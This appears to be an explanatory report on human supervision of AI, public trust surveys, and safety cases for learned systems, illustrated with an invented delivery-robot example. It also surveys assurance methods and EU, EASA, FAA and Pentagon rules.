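Israelsen and Ahmed advise designers to target people's behaviour, such as which tasks they hand over to a system, rather than their trust, which nobody can measure directly. They also distinguish the assurances a system gives its users from the evidence a certifying authority needs.

A machine's assessment of itself is most believable when it depends on things that conventional instruments can measure, such as wind or battery charge, and least believable when it comes from the component whose output is in doubt, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

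### Watching a system that rarely fails

Many designs rely on a person to watch the machine and step in. With these designs, Tate's third condition, that people dependably use the system correctly, becomes harder to meet as the machine improves.

Suppose an operator notices something odd, such as a twitch of the steering, in 90% of the hours in which a system fails and in 1% of all other hours. If the system fails in one hour out of 100, nearly half of these signs mean a failure. If it fails in one hour out of 10,000, fewer than one in 100 do. An operator who learns to ignore them is responding sensibly to experience, but will respond late to a real failure. Long uneventful periods also bore people, as they did the operator in Tempe, and give them no practice at taking over. Berger, Analytis and colleagues call it a paradox that giving people the final say over AI advice can erode their ability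 to use it.

Supervision can add less when a system rarely fails, because a supervisor with almost nothing to do may miss more of the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures. One failure then gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers make the system ten times more reliable, but the supervisor now catches only 20% of the failures, so one gets through every 12,500 hours. Anyone who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 90% would have predicted one every 100,000 hours.

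A person supervising an AI can also do harm by overruling its correct decisions. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes studies of radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people assisted by AI did worse than the AI alone. Laws such as the European AI Act still require human oversight for high-risk uses, partly because a person, unlike a program, can be held responsible.

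Supervision works better when the person has something to do. Doctors can record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which keeps them in practice and makes disagreements visible. Drivers can't do this at 40 mph, but a company could put them through simulated failures and measure how often and how quickly they respond. If they respond poorly, the car needs some other safeguard.

### What surveys of public trust measure

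Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Each person read a description of generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general, and answered questions about it. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

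The survey answers measure attitudes to a broad category. "Healthcare AI" includes good and bad products, and few respondents can have seen error rates for any of them. A hospital could replace a poor system with an excellent one without changing the answers. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that trust also varies widely across 37 countries. People in many of those countries use the same few chatbots, so although the chatbots may work better in some languages than in others, much of the variation probably reflects differences between the people and their institutions.

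Trust can fall while systems improve. In the United States, 27% of adults told Gallup (2026) that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. That question is about companies' conduct, which people may judge harshly no matter how accurate the models become.

Surveys like these help predict whether people will accept or avoid a technology. They can't show whether the public trusts AI too little or too much, because that depends on how well particular systems work. A campaign that raised trust without improving the systems would reduce disuse of the good ones but increase misuse of the bad ones.

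## How is the evidence combined into a decision to rely on a system?

A town council deciding whether a company's delivery robots may cross its roads needs to know whether the robots are safe enough on those roads. Surveys of trust in AI are little use for this. The company can supply test results, a proof about the motor controller and a list of past incidents, but none of these is enough on its own. Engineers combine them in an argument called an assurance case, which they usually call a safety case if it is about safety.

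### A safety case for a delivery robot

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the evidence or smaller claims that support it.

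Engineers usually draw a case as a tree with the main claim at the top. One common notation, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, is named after the tree's three parts. Another, the Goal Structuring Notation, uses the terms goals, strategies and solutions for these parts, and has a separate symbol for context such as the operating domain.

Suppose the company's robot carries groceries at walking pace (all details and numbers here are invented). Its operating domain is marked crossings in one town, on two-lane roads with a 30 mph limit and a clear view for at least 150 metres each way, in daylight and without snow or fog. The top claim is that at most one in 100,000 of the robot's crossings in this domain is unsafe, meaning that a driver has to brake hard or swerve to avoid hitting it.

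| | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot can cross safely if no vehicle is approaching within 100 metres | A calculation, and track tests of the robot's speed |
| 2 | The robot overlooks such a vehicle in at most one crossing in 200,000 | 600,000 recorded crossings without a miss |
| 3 | A breakdown almost never strands the robot in the road | Tests in which engineers cause faults on purpose |
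| 4 | The robot crosses only inside its operating domain | A proof about its geofence, and tests of its light and weather sensors |

In the calculation for subclaim 1, the robot needs six seconds to cross the road, because it takes a second to set off and then covers 7.5 metres at 1.5 metres per second. A car at 30 mph travels 80 metres in that time. The 100-metre rule therefore leaves some margin, and allows for a car at 37 mph.

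But a car at 50 mph would travel 134 metres in six seconds. This is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. The company could answer it with measured speeds from the town's roads or make the robot wait for a larger gap.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter version of the method called Assurance 2.0. In an ordinary assurance case, the subclaims may all be true without making the top claim true, and nobody may notice. Assurance 2.0 requires a side-claim stating why the subclaims are enough. For the robot, the side-claim would be that an unsafe crossing can happen only through a bad rule, an overlooked vehicle, a breakdown or a departure from the operating domain. Once this is written down, it is easy to challenge. For instance, a teenager could push the robot into the road, so the company needs either another subclaim or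 a reason to accept that risk.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest is the logarithm of

P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A robot that just meets subclaim 2 has a 99.5% chance of getting through 1,000 recorded crossings without a miss, and a robot that misses ten times as often has a 95% chance. The ratio is only 1.05, so a clean result hardly favours the claim. With 60,000 recordings, the chances are 74% and 5%, and the ratio is about 15.

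Assessors should accept a case only if its conclusion is indefeasible, meaning that they have looked for doubts so thoroughly that they don't expect new information to change the decision. They may leave some doubts unresolved if they have examined them and judged the remaining risk acceptable. This standard is sensible but very demanding for a machine on an open street, because the assessors have to judge how likely they are to have overlooked something.

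### Following one failure through the case

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that some published defeaters, or doubts, are too vague to be useful and amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers on how engineers record defeaters, drew up 16 criteria for a good record, and designed a card for recording the what, why, who, when, where and how of each one.

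Suppose the robot sets off in front of an oncoming car on a clear January afternoon. The low sun is behind the car, and the driver has to brake hard. A shortened card for this failure might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does it challenge? | Subclaim 2: the vision system overlooked a car against the low sun |
| Why does it matter? | The case assumes that the recordings match real conditions, but most date from summer |
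| Who examined it? | A vision engineer and an outside safety assessor |
| When does it arise? | Early and late on clear days, mostly in winter |
| Where does it apply? | The camera and vision software, on roads that run towards the sun |
| How will the company respond? | The robot will not cross when the sun is low and close to the camera's line of sight |

The failure casts doubt on the evidence as well as the claim. If only 3,000 of the 600,000 recordings have a low sun, then by the failure-free formula the robot could still overlook a vehicle in one of every 1,000 low-sun crossings. If 5% of winter crossings have a low sun, the robot could overlook a vehicle in one of every 20,000 winter crossings from this cause alone, ten times the rate subclaim 2 allows.

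The company could retrain the vision system or add a radar, and then test the new version. It would need 60,000 low-sun crossings without a miss to show that glare causes no more than half of the misses subclaim 2 allows, and all other causes together would have to stay within the other half. Keeping the robot off the road in low sun is quicker. The robot can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and its location, so this check doesn't depend on machine learning. The company would lose about 5% of its winter crossings.

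Some doubt remains after this change. Sunlight reflected off a wet road or a shop window can also dazzle a camera, and the rule does not cover reflections. If nobody thought of winter sun when choosing the recordings, the company may have missed other conditions too. The card should record both doubts, and someone with the authority to accept them should sign it.

Gohar and colleagues give a similar example for a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. Its sensors sometimes disagree, and the drone then alternates between "avoid" and "ignore", much as Uber's software kept changing its label in Tempe. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. But the card also lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes, which this remedy does not address, so it is reasonable that the card is still marked "open".

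The cards look useful, especially when one team writes a case and another has to maintain it. But the evidence so far is two worked examples and twelve more cards. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether cards help reviewers find more problems.

### Methods for learned components

The best-known method of building a safety case for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and comes with a template for the part of the safety case that the evidence supports.

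| Stage | Work | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | State what the component does and which safety requirements depend on it | It must report vehicles approaching within 100 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into requirements that testers can measure | An allowed miss rate, and the light and weather in which it applies |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Recordings from every season, with a separate set for the final tests |
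| 4. Learning | Train the model and justify the choices made | A network small enough to run on the robot's computer |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on data its developers have not used | Another team runs the final recordings |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model, and plan for wrong outputs | Tests on the robot itself, including with a dirty lens |

The winter recordings belong in stage 3, but the data team will look for them only if someone in stage 2 has listed low sun as a condition. AMLAS shows where to record that condition, but people still have to think of it. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, not the whole robot.

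UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, covers the whole system. It requires companies to produce a safety case, have it independently assessed, and consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes. It does not prescribe particular tests or state how safe a vehicle has to be. This makes it adaptable to new technology, but two companies can both follow it and accept quite different risks.

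General-purpose AI is harder to fit into a safety case. Lee and colleagues list several reasons:

- Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't analyse all the hazards in advance.
- Many tasks have no agreed right answer. The case then has to rest on a comparison, for instance that the system is no worse than the people who did the job before, although nobody may have measured how well they did it.
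- A company that builds on someone else's model may not control its updates. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the evidence describes a system that is no longer in use.

They offer templates and reusable arguments for these situations and illustrate them with a government system that evaluates tenders. A template for comparisons can remind an author to measure the human baseline, but the author still has to do the measuring.

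*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that accept instructions in ordinary language. The instruction "reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous with a child behind the car, so the system has to judge each instruction in context. The paper's method, RAISE, adapts a standard hazard analysis to nine situations, such as overtaking and stopping at an intersection. In each situation, analysts work out what could go wrong if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction and what should happen if it obeyed a safe one. The safety case then uses one reusable argument that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another that it accepts safe ones. It needs both because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first argument but be useless.

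Yu and colleagues built part of a case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator. They left ambiguous and malicious instructions, which are probably the hardest, for later work. The exercise shows that engineers can write such a case, but not that SimLingo is safe.

### Indicators that a claim is weakening

A safety case usually becomes less convincing after it is finished, because towns change their roads, cameras age and engineers update the software. UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators. Koopman, the standard's principal author, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

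Counting collisions would be a slow way to discover that the robot's vision was getting worse. The company could instead count the crossings in which the robot first notices a vehicle less than 120 metres away. These crossings need not be dangerous, because the rule only requires 100 metres, but they should be rare. Suppose the maximum rate claimed in the case is two per 100,000 crossings, and the fleet makes 100,000 crossings a month.

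The company then has to choose a threshold. If the true rate is two a month, chance alone will produce five or more in about one month in 19, and seven or more in about one month in 220, so a threshold of seven causes few false alarms. But if the true rate doubles to four, the company will wait nine months on average for an alarm with a threshold of seven, and less than three with a threshold of five. When detecting a problem late could lead to a death, the lower threshold is probably worth the extra false alarms.

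Indicators would have been useful for some of Waymo's problems, since its cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. But an indicator covers only the claims that somebody wrote down and found a way to measure. The robot can't count vehicles it doesn't detect, so the company needs another source, such as a roadside camera or complaints from drivers.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

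Leveson has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People trying to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so she recommends that they look for ways it could be unsafe. Defeaters are meant to address this criticism by making the people who write a safety case argue against it. They address it only partly, because the writers can choose doubts they know how to resolve. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and suggest outside assessment and automatic searches of failure records to counter it.

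The best-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had seriously underestimated the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the contractor had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for more than 30 years, so the case became a paperwork exercise.

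Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases". This seems right, because a competent analysis of the same hazards might have prevented the Nimrod accident. But having a safety case may have done harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have kept asking questions.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Industries that adopted them usually changed their regulators, equipment and training at about the same time, often after a disaster, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Supporters can fairly reply that the alternatives are no better tested for learned components, and that detailed rules work badly when nobody yet knows what the rules should be. A written case also gives outsiders an argument they can criticise.

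A related dispute is whether to express confidence in a case as a number. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the robot's four subclaims, and the doubts are independent, they should be about 81% sure that all four are true. If the subclaims must be either all true or all false, the figure is 95%, and if at most one can be false, it is 80%. Doubt about the side-claim lowers all three figures. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed published methods for such calculations in 2017 and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system.

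Bloomfield and Rushby would check the argument's logic first and use probabilities only once the logic is sound. Some number is still hard to avoid when combining the case with evidence from test driving, because conservative Bayesian inference starts from the assessor's prior confidence, and the case is the natural place to justify that confidence. The safest course is to publish the number with the reasons for it and check whether a lower one would change the decision.

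### Who decides, and by what rule

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 15* summarises those on performance and security. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by what measure. It must also be protected against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article gives no figures, so developers and regulators have to work out what is appropriate for each use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

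None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling identical units. For systems with learned components, the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

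One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one of these standards, on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work, not how often its product may fail.

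If the delivery robot counts as machinery, different rules will apply. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. The European Commission has to add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), wants evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody independently checks everything it produces. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third version of its technical guidance in June 2026. The specifications are still a proposal, and according to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the agency planned a second proposal to fit them to the rules for each area of aviation.

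Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, compare EASA's approach with that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. In one of these projects, Cofer's employer, Collins Aerospace, agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network met the rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore.

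Both authorities have started with functions whose failure would do limited harm. Aviation grades software by how serious a failure could be, with level A for catastrophic failures and later letters for less serious ones. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept machine learning only below level B, and a joint international standard, ED-324, will initially cover only levels C and D. They expected the standard in mid-2026, but the drafting group's page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

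The FAA worries that that standard concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little guidance on evaluating the finished one. A careful process is good evidence that developers have avoided known mistakes, but the robot's developers could have followed every stage of AMLAS and still overlooked the winter sun. Tests of the finished model can reveal such a mistake, but only under the conditions somebody chose to test, so a case for a learned component needs both kinds of evidence.

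The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as revised in January 2023, called for realistic tests against opponents who adapt. If machine learning later changed how a weapon operated, the weapon had to be tested again. The directive also required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It set no maximum failure rate, so those officials had to judge whether the evidence was good enough. A manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems followed in December 2024.
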